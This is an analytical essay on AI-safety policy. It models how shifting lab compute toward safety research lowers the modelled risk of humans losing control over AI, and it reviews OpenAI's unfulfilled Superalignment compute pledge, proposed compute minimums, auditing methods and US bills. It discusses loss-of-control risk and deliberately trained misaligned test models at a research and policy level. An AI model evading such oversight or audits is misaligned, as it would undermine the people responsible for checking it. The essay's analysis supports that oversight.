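Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard. The hazard is the monthly rate at which people permanently lose control over AI, given that they haven't lost it yet:

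hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard from spending a month with models at the current capability level, and k is the hazard from moving up to stronger ones. H is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Half of safety learning needs no compute of its own, because a lab learns some things just by watching the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up safety learning by 37 percent.

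A regulator picks the shares of compute that minimize H, within two limits. Customers can lose only a fixed amount of service, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan measures service as the square root of customers' compute times the quality of the model, so each chip customers lose reduces service more than the one before. In the baseline, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the service they would get during a full-speed takeoff, which is 0.37 percent of what they would get over five years. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US labs stopped.

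### Moving ten points of compute

Suppose the regulator moves ten percentage points of compute to safety research. If the points come from serving customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and every model arrives on schedule. Customers keep 35 of their 45 points, and √(35/45) is about 0.88, so they lose about 12 percent of their service during the takeoff. This loss is slightly over the budget, which allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent rather than the 15 percent in this example.

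If the ten points come from capability research, the speed of research at any given capability and date changes by a factor of

√(40/50) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89

The takeoff would last about 20 months if the stock of chips were fixed. It lasts 19.3 months because the stock grows, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan's equations give these results for the two moves, with a full-speed risk of 75 percent:

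| | Ten points from customers | Ten points from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Research, safety and customer shares | 50, 15 and 35% | 40, 15 and 45% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 19.3 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| Service lost, relative to a full-speed takeoff | 12% | 13 to 24% |

Taking the chips from capability research lowers the risk more, because safety knowledge has about five more weeks to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. The delay also means more time spent with models that are already dangerous, but with Gan's numbers this matters less.

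### What customers gain when capability research ends

The loss ranges from 13 to 24 percent, depending on whether customers can use the compute that becomes free after the takeoff. In the model, no capability research remains to be done at that point, which frees half of the lab's compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent. A five-week delay then postpones both that increase and the arrival of better models, and customers lose 24 percent of their service. If they can't use more than 45 percent, the delay only postpones the better models, and they lose 13 percent.

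Gan compares small changes from the point where customers have already given up the whole budget and have 35.2 percent of the compute. Moving one more point from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days, and cuts H by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers would. Moving a point from customers reduces service by 0.39 units. Moving one from research reduces it by 0.66 units if customers can use all the freed compute, and by 0.37 if they can't use any of it.

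Capability research should give up the next chip for safety research if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff. Above that share, customers should give it up, and at exactly 63.5 percent the two choices are equally good.

The lab's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so to reach the 63.5 percent threshold, customers would have to use about 11 times as much compute as they had at the start. Anthropic doesn't have enough compute to meet customer demand, but its spending on serving customers grew only 2.3 times in a year, so it isn't clear that they could use 11 times as much in 18 months.

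Customers may also need time to put the freed chips to use. If this takes them 6 to 24 months after the takeoff, delay loses more value because it pushes back the whole expansion. If the amount of compute they can use depends on the calendar date instead, finishing early gains them less. Taking compute from research then loses less value than taking it from customers if customers would need more than about 53 months from the start of the takeoff to use all the compute.

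A lab might also keep half of its chips on research after the takeoff, to build something even stronger. Customers would then gain little from an early finish, and by Gan's test capability research would be the better source of compute. Gan sets aside a version of this case because, in the model, research can't achieve anything after the endpoint, so the chips would be wasted. That is consistent with the model, but it isn't a good guide to what a lab would do with the best AI researchers in the world.

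### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on several of Gan's other choices. A higher threshold favours taking compute from research. If it is above 95 percent, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip not assigned to safety research.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Research speed responds weakly to compute (elasticity 0.3) | 98.2% |
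| Research speed responds in full proportion (elasticity 1) | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no compute | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| The value of extra service falls off faster (power ¼ instead of ½) | 239.9% |
| The value of extra service falls off more slowly (power ¾) | 42.9% |
| The service budget is 34.5% | 106.5% |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

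Customers' responses to price changes give some evidence of how quickly the value of extra service falls. If prices reflect what the last unit of service is worth to customers, Gan's square root implies that a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 2 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run cut of just over 1 percent, which means customers value the service they already have much more than additional service. A model fitted to those estimates would take chips from research in every case. But buyers respond more to prices when they have years to adjust, so the square root may not be far off in the long run.

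The evidence is less clear on how much losing compute slows research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. In its main version, labour is a good substitute. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace compute at all. If the second version is right, a lab that loses research chips probably slows down a lot, which is a reason to take the chips from customers instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of compute for experiments as only a possible bottleneck. It also counts the inference used to run AI systems as researchers as an input, so a lab that cuts research's share of compute loses some of its labour too.

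Gan finds that the compute should always come from capability research if the elasticity is below 0.31 and from customers if it is above 0.85. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to rule out either case.

### How the answer flips at a high research share

The share of compute that labs give to capability research is easier to observe, and it varies enough between labs to change which side should give up compute. At the baseline budget, if research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, taking it from research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. If research starts with less than 42 percent, taking it from customers always causes the smaller loss.

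Suppose a lab gives 65 percent of its compute to research, 5 percent to safety and 30 percent to customers. Taking ten percentage points from research slows it by 8 percent, compared with 11 percent at the baseline lab. Taking ten points from customers cuts their service by 18 percent, compared with 12 percent at the baseline lab. The losses differ because this lab starts with more compute for research and less for customers.

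Anthropic may be a lab of this kind. Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work, because at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate for free users lowers that share to 66 percent, and if 6 percent of the remainder is safety research, capability research has at most 62 percent. With no free users at all, the same calculation gives 69 percent. Any non-research internal use would lower both figures. The 64 percent line falls within this range, so the accounts are not enough to determine which side of it Anthropic is on.

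Anthropic keeps chips in research while customers ask for more, which makes Gan's conclusion more likely to be true. But Anthropic values those chips partly because they keep it ahead of its rivals, and a regulator acting for the public has little reason to count that benefit.

The choice also matters more at a lab like this. Suppose customers can't use the freed chips, and the regulator can change the shares during the takeoff. Cutting research as well as customers then lowers the risk by 8.5 points more than cutting customers alone when the research share is 65 percent, compared with 0.9 points more at the baseline lab.

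A fixed rule about whether customers or research should give up compute could soon be out of date. OpenAI's estimated research share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. On Gan's figures, the 2024 share would call for cutting research however much compute customers could use. The 2025 share would put OpenAI at the baseline, where the answer depends on how much customers can use.

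### Why safety spending should come early

Most of the comparisons so far keep the shares of compute constant throughout the takeoff. The regulator can do better with the same budget by giving safety research more compute early and less later. What researchers learn in the first month protects every later model, but by the last month there are almost no later models left to protect. Taking the compute early also takes less service away from customers, because the lab has only an eighth as many chips at the start as at the end, and its models are worse.

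If safety research gets a constant share and customers give up all the compute it gains, the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The risk falls to 52.1 percent under a simple schedule that gives safety about 26 percent of the compute until capability reaches 0.3, around month 12, and 5 percent after that. The best schedule Gan found changes the shares up to 11 times and lowers the risk to 51 percent. It starts with more than a third of the compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway up the scale, around month 15. The second half of the scale takes only the last three months, so the early period of extra safety research covers most of the takeoff.

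With larger budgets, taking chips from research as well makes a bigger difference:

| Service budget | Customers give up all of it | Research too, if customers can use all freed chips | Research too, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Each figure is the probability of catastrophe under the best schedule Gan found. At the larger budgets, customers have little compute left, so losing each further chip hurts them more. At budgets of about 30 percent or more, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything. Most of the cuts to research come near the start of the takeoff, when waiting is still fairly safe.

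The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It expects smarter AI to make each month of safety work much more valuable, and most of the danger comes late as well. Gan's baseline assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. The case for spending early relative to customer service can reverse only if that productivity more than triples during the takeoff. Pachocki observes that alignment has tended to advance along with AI in general, which gives some reason to expect an increase but doesn't show how large it would be.

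Another of Gan's assumptions that favours early spending is that safety learning depends on safety's share of the compute, not on its number of chips. Under this assumption, a safety team with a steady 5 percent of the compute would learn no faster after 18 months, even though it would have eight times as many chips. If learning did grow with the number of chips, late spending would look better.

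The best schedule immediately raises safety's share of compute about sevenfold, and a lab may also find it hard to use the increase well right away. The formula assumes that seven times the compute makes learning only about 1.8 times as fast, but a safety team short of people or ideas might not achieve even that.

### How much depends on the assumed risks

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on an assumed starting risk and isn't a forecast. The AI Futures Project used 75 percent "for the sake of example" when describing how a regulator might cap risk. Gan treats it as the top of a range and also uses 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The same kind of schedule lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. It lowers a 10 percent risk, which is close to the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, to about 5 percent.

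In each of these results, the schedule cuts the cumulative hazard, H, by a little under half. The starting probability affects how many percentage points this removes, but not the threshold or who should give up the compute.

The cut of nearly half depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan also had to assume. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation based on risk assessments could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan applies that 40 percent to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that far. By this calculation, a year of safety research with 5 percent of the compute removes about 64 percent of the danger from every later model, though no experiment supports such a figure.

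The best schedule would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51 if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30. The whole policy would be nearly useless if safety research were only a quarter as productive as assumed and the other dangers were unchanged. The risk at full speed would then be 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 97.

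The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because the final AI helps align its successors. If a quarter of the final monthly danger from existing models remained and then faded as safety knowledge grew, the risk would be 96 percent at full speed and 85 percent with the same constant share. If all of it remained, the risk would be over 99 percent either way. Yet the threshold would rise only from 63.5 to about 66 percent. Gan's answer on who should give up the compute is therefore much less sensitive to this assumption than the estimates of how much risk the policy removes.

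### Spillovers and rivals

In most of Gan's calculations, safety research does not advance capability. In the cases with a spillover, each point of safety compute speeds up capability as much as a fifth of a point of capability research does. With the constant share, the spillover barely changes the risk after moving the chips, which is 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. But stronger models arrive a little sooner, so customers lose less service, and the regulator could fit more safety research within the same budget. A regulator who knew about the spillover could lower the risk by another 5.4 points.

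Gan finds that uncertainty about these spillovers worsens outcomes more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Without spillovers, a regulator who commits to constant shares in advance ends up within 0.3 points of the best constant choice in the baseline scenario, and within about 1.1 points when Gan varies the scenario's other numbers. It is therefore worth checking whether a lab's safety projects also improve its models. The one-fifth figure is another assumption, and the spillover could be much larger for work like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

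Gan's regulator also controls a single lab, which always complies. The 12-month limit on delay represents competition from rivals, and no schedule in the main cases causes a delay of more than 5.5 months. Even that could be too long for a lab acting alone, since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Rivals can also undo some of the benefit. In a companion model of three racing labs, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent but lets the labs divide the rest, and they put all of it into capability research. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also agreed on the research share that suited them best as a group. Labs in that model earn nothing from customers during the race, so a real lab wouldn't cut customers off completely. But a lab that must find chips for safety and can choose where to get them has a reason to take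 them from customers, even when taking them from research would be better for everyone.

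## Promises and proposed rules that reserve a share of compute for safety

A lab can promise to set compute aside for safety, so that its safety researchers don't have to compete for it with customers and capability researchers every quarter. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023. Within a year it had disbanded the team at the centre of the promise, which was worded so vaguely that it is still hard to say whether the company kept it.

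### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try, within four years, to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a very large amount of compute. It would first need a way to train that system and check the result. It would also train some misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods would catch them.

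OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

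Those two words matter because OpenAI's stock of chips was growing fast. The promise also left open how long OpenAI would use the chips for alignment. It could mean using a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 for all four years, or using a fifth of the computing that all those chips could do in one year, spread over four years.

Suppose OpenAI's total compute triples every year, which is an assumption and not a figure from the company. If it reserves 20 percent of the 2023 stock throughout, the safety share after n years is

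20% / 3ⁿ

or 6.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. Spreading the 20 percent over four years gives a quarter of that. The table treats each year's compute as constant, so the total over the four years is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the first year's.

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
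| 20% of the 2023 stock, reserved throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The most generous interpretation gives alignment 40 times as much compute as the least generous. Faster growth widens the gap. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending did up to mid-2026, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be 0.3 percent of its total after three years.

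It is also unclear whether "secured" covers only the chips OpenAI was already running or also those it had under contract for later delivery. If including the contracted chips doubled the total, every figure in the table except those in the first row would double.

OpenAI's researchers apparently didn't know which meaning applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to someone familiar with the team's work, nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Waiting made some sense because the plan needed most of its compute once the automated researcher existed. But by then, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be a much smaller share of the company's compute. In the table's last row, the team saves 17 of its 20 percentage points for the final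 year and still gets less than 1 percent of the company's compute.

### What happened to the team

The Superalignment team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra compute, which the company called "flex" compute. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its total never came close to 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute, and that OpenAI's leaders still routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

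The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever stopped working with the team. The sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team's compute seems to have depended on one executive's standing in the company, which a reserved share is supposed to prevent.

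Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after news of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its four-year promise, and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied by thanking Leike and saying they wanted to raise their safety work to match the stakes. Kahn understood their plan as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on much stronger future ones.

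Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike's public account matches theirs, and several people confirmed the main points, so there is good evidence that the refusals happened.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

That summer, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked the company to describe the steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage if it was no. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to give 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Since he answered yes, the senators hadn't asked him for a percentage.

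Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports him, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also said the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate and already under way. On Altman's account, that existing work could count toward the commitment. If it already used 10 percent of the relevant compute, OpenAI would have been halfway to its target without reallocating any.

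Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date". Without them, his promise literally covered a fifth of a much larger and growing stock of compute, though for a much broader set of work. He probably did not mean to enlarge the promise, since the letter to the senators still referred to resources that OpenAI "had secured".

Many readers in 2023 would have expected OpenAI to give its new team about a fifth of its chips, and it clearly didn't. It is much harder to show that the company broke its literal promise. The four years don't end until July 2027, and if 20 percent means a fifth of one year's use of the 2023 stock, OpenAI could still provide all of it. At the assumed growth rate, that would be 0.7 percent of the company's compute in the final year, or less than three days of running all its chips.

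A useful promise would need to specify the total compute that the share applies to, the period it covers, the kinds of work that count, and who gets to use the chips. Someone outside the company would also need to check the records.

### Reserving a share of budgets or chips

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's summary. The target applies to spending, which accountants already know how to check, but a lab could meet it with much less than a third of its compute. Suppose compute takes 60 percent of the research budget, and staff and other costs take 40 percent. If safety gets half of the staff and other costs, it needs only 22 percent of the compute to reach a third of the budget. "Ethical use" is also a broad category, and could include ordinary work on privacy or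 bias.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government set minimum shares for how frontier companies use their compute. A company would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it makes public, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. These numbers are examples, not firm recommendations. The company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits.

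If a rule reserved compute only for safety, a lab could meet it by taking chips from its customers. With 70 percent set aside for customers, any increase in the safety share has to come from capability research. The AI Futures Project notes that a customer minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, because any chips customers didn't use would have to sit idle.

The proposed minimums would roughly double the share of compute that Anthropic devotes to serving customers and multiply the share for safety research by six. In the first half of 2026, at most about a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, and safety research seems to have received about 4 percent. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 5 percent would slow it by about two thirds.

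The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government first to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that work. The proposal would not reserve a fixed share for safety. The resources could go to customers and new applications, or to research that makes models safer or helps society withstand the harm models could do.

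IFP's approach requires little if the dangerous kind of research never arrives. But it guarantees no compute for safety research, even after a company crosses a threshold. A lab free to choose would probably use most of the chips to serve paying customers. IFP would like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating advanced AI, to write guidelines that include a suitable split between capability research and safety techniques. IFP doesn't propose numbers or ask companies to commit to the guidelines now.

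CAISI would need many more people to do this. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and has suggested 184 staff. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside the labs and sign contracts with the labs, for example to subsidise compute for alignment teams. A subsidy could pay for extra safety compute without requiring a minimum share, though a lab might then spend less of its own money on it.

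### How a lab could relabel its work

A lab can meet a minimum share for safety without changing how it uses its compute. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 5 going to safety research, 8 to monitoring and 12 to training that makes its model both safer and more useful. If a rule requires 25 units for safety and lets the lab decide what counts, the lab can comply by counting all three.

A budget rule makes relabeling even easier, because a lab can also relabel people. A product manager who handles customers' complaints about harmful answers does some safety work, and the lab could count the whole salary as safety spending. Under IFP's rule, a lab would instead be tempted to describe its automated research as not automated or risky enough to meet the threshold.

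The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the results and code from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab could still use that compute for capability research, but its rivals would get the findings too. Suppose a capability project uses $10 million of compute and would earn the lab $30 million if the result stayed secret. If rivals can also use the result, the project might earn only $4 million, a loss of $6 million. The lab would then do better to use the chips for safety research it wants done anyway.

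This incentive is weaker if rivals can't use what the lab publishes. A training trick may depend on details of a model's design, and the AI Futures Project would let labs keep code secret if it reveals those details. In the example, the published result might then still earn the lab $20 million. Auditors with access to the full records are supposed to make sure that the lab publishes any capability progress, so they would have to recognise it. That still requires judgement, though it is easier than classifying every project.

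Having to publish can also make safety research worse. If publishing an experiment on a frontier model would reveal the model's design, a lab may use an older model instead, where the results are less useful. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to keep more of their work secret. Some tests would also need this permission because they contain dangerous information, such as detailed instructions for growing a pathogen. The project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it advanced capability, and adjust these exceptions before raising the minimum.

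Alternatively, auditors could check privately that the compute goes to safety research, and estimate how much the lab gains from any capability findings. The government would then adjust the minimum. If a fifth of the value of the safety compute goes to capability, a lab would have to reserve 31 percent of its compute to provide the equivalent of 25 percent for safety. This keeps sensitive findings secret, but it depends heavily on an estimate that nobody yet knows how to make well.

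In its own forecast of the policy's effects, the AI Futures Project assumes that honest safety research using the 25 percent would also advance capability, by as much as another 5 percent of compute used for capability research would. That doubles the effective capability compute. With Gan's square root, capability research would run at 45 percent of its original speed instead of 32 percent.

The customer minimum has a similar weakness. A lab could sell inference to a contractor, who uses it to write training problems and sells them back to the lab. The chips would be serving an outside customer, but the work would help train the next model. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ask labs not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. That rule would deprive labs of useful data, since customers' use of a model shows where it fails.

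### What chip records can and cannot show

A lab's records can show which chips ran a job and for how long. An auditor can add up the chip-hours used and compare the total with the chip-hours available from all the chips the lab owns or rents. A lab with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If it reports only 14 million, the other 2.8 million were either idle or spent on unreported jobs, and the lab's electricity use should help show which.

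The records can also show how heavily the chips were used and how they exchanged data. A large training run usually has thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while many customer requests need only a few chips each. IFP describes meters that could infer the type of work from signals such as power use, without sensitive information leaving the data centre.

Measuring how much compute a job uses doesn't reveal what the job is for. Reinforcement learning to make a model more honest can use the same chips, software and power as reinforcement learning to make it better at programming. Only the training data and the scoring rule differ. Interpretability experiments and tests of whether a model will help with a cyberattack both run the model much as customer requests do. Chip records are therefore much better evidence of whether a company has kept to a limit on total training than of whether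 it has devoted a minimum share of compute to safety research.

The reported share can also be misleading if the rule counts chip-hours. Suppose a lab gives safety researchers 25 percent of its chip-hours, all on old chips that do a third as many operations per hour as the new chips used for everything else. Safety then gets only 10 percent of the operations. A rule could count operations instead, but different chips reach different fractions of their advertised speed, so auditors would need measurements of actual speed as well as a list of the hardware.

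To find out what a job was for, an auditor has to look at its code, data and results, and probably talk to the researchers. Auditors can do this for a sample of jobs. If a fraction p of the safety compute has the wrong label, and they pick n jobs at random in proportion to compute, their chance of picking at least one mislabelled job is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If auditors check 30 randomly chosen jobs, the number in Dean and Larsen's proposal, they have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one mislabelled job when a tenth of the safety compute is mislabelled. The chance is only 45 percent when a fiftieth is mislabelled. If auditors recognise a wrong label only half the time, the 96 percent falls to 79 percent. Random checks are therefore good at catching large-scale relabelling, but poor at measuring small amounts of it or settling disputes about jobs that really do mix safety with other work.

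IFP lists some tools that could reduce how much a lab has to reveal. Chips could produce secure records of how a lab used them. An auditor's computer could rerun a small sample of the work to check it against what the lab reported. A trusted AI could inspect confidential files, report only whether the lab followed the rule, and then have its memory wiped. An AI inspector might be able to judge a computing job's purpose, which the other tools can't do by themselves, but both sides would have to trust its judgement.

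None of these tools is ready, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. IFP proposes test clusters that could cost tens of millions of dollars, and a contest in which teams try to break mock agreements without getting caught. IFP and the AI Futures Project think domestic rules could begin without these tools, because a government can threaten a company with penalties and send in auditors. The tools matter more for agreements between countries, because countries can hide whole data centres from each other.

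Some auditors already work inside AI labs, but not to check how compute is used. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments of its alignment and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, as each assessment requires. This is much of what an auditor would need to check what a compute job is for, although thezvi thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

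The publication terms would be a problem for compute audits. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told an auditor that a "safety" job was really product training, the auditor might have to find other evidence before telling the public. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

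### What the bills in Congress would do

No bill before the US Congress appears to set a minimum share of compute for safety research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models, but the comparison doesn't mention a minimum share of compute.

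The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reserving compute for safety. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs include compute, so CAISI could presumably limit how much of it a company uses for capability research. But this wouldn't reserve any for safety. If a lab had to cut capability research from 60 percent of its compute to 40 percent, it could use all the freed compute to serve customers and leave safety at 5 percent. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

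Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company might do more safety research to get approval, but it could decide how much to do. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, would have made developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

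Other proposals address different parts of the problem. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down, another on tracking AI agents, and a planned ban on superintelligence. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which IFP discusses, would protect people who report legal violations or dangers to the public. It could help enforce a compute minimum, since researchers know what their computing jobs are for. But it would protect someone who reported misuse of the reserved chips only if that misuse were illegal or dangerous to the public, so Congress would need to set the minimum first.

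The five main principles of Amodei's proposals for legislation don't include a share of compute for safety either. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with employee-like access, speed limits on AI's self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. If the government tied further capability growth to better safeguards, a lab would have a reason to fund whatever safety work that required, but less reason to fund research that might help only years later.

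For now, the White House relies on voluntary commitments. This autumn's White House Accord, which AI company leaders signed, includes robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review, according to thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Those auditors could check what share of compute goes to safety if someone gave them that job, but they would need a required share to compare it with.

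### Cost, foreign rivals and waste

The most obvious objection to a minimum share is its cost. WLRN reports that Donald Trump has said the regulation AI leaders were calling for in September could bankrupt their companies. Raising Anthropic's safety share from 4 to 25 percent would have moved about $1.9 billion of its compute to safety in the first half of 2026.

Under the AI Futures Project's rule, though, the company would also have far more compute to sell. Raising the share used to serve customers from about 34 to 70 percent would have added about $3.2 billion of compute. Even at a tenth of Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of compute, this addition would have brought in about $2.2 billion. The main harm to the company would come later, as its models improved more slowly. That would hurt less if every US lab had to follow the same rule, because customers couldn't switch to an American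 rival whose models were improving faster.

If rules are enforced only in the US, customers might switch to Chinese models. IFP warns that such rules could put US companies at a disadvantage, and estimates that Chinese models and those anyone can download are about eight months behind the frontier. Amodei raises a similar worry in the second part of his pacing essay, where he rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

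The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US labs would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the answers of American models and use American research. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Meanwhile, labs could improve their security, since a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model. The National reports that Amodei would add stronger export controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights and algorithms.

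These replies are more convincing for a small minimum than for one that nearly stops capability research. Under Gan's square-root relationship, cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent of a lab's compute slows that research by about 5 percent. Over a year, the lab would lose less than three weeks of progress, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. The 25 and 70 percent minimums would use up the lead much faster. The publication rule could shorten it further, because Chinese labs would read any capability findings that came out of the safety compute. They would also get the safety methods, which would benefit everyone if those methods prevented an accident.

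A minimum share could also waste compute, because a lab whose safety team is short of ideas may run large experiments to use up its quota. The option to donate compute helps, since outside researchers may make better use of the chips than the lab's own team, but those researchers would need access to suitable models.

The AI Futures Project recommends testing a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety now, before anyone needs the stricter version. At the lower end, Anthropic would have to add only about one percentage point to its current safety share if its existing work qualified, or about $90 million of compute over six months at its early 2026 spending. The main difficulty would be deciding which work qualifies and how much of it to publish. A trial could show whether auditors and labs can agree on that before the requirement covers more of the chips.
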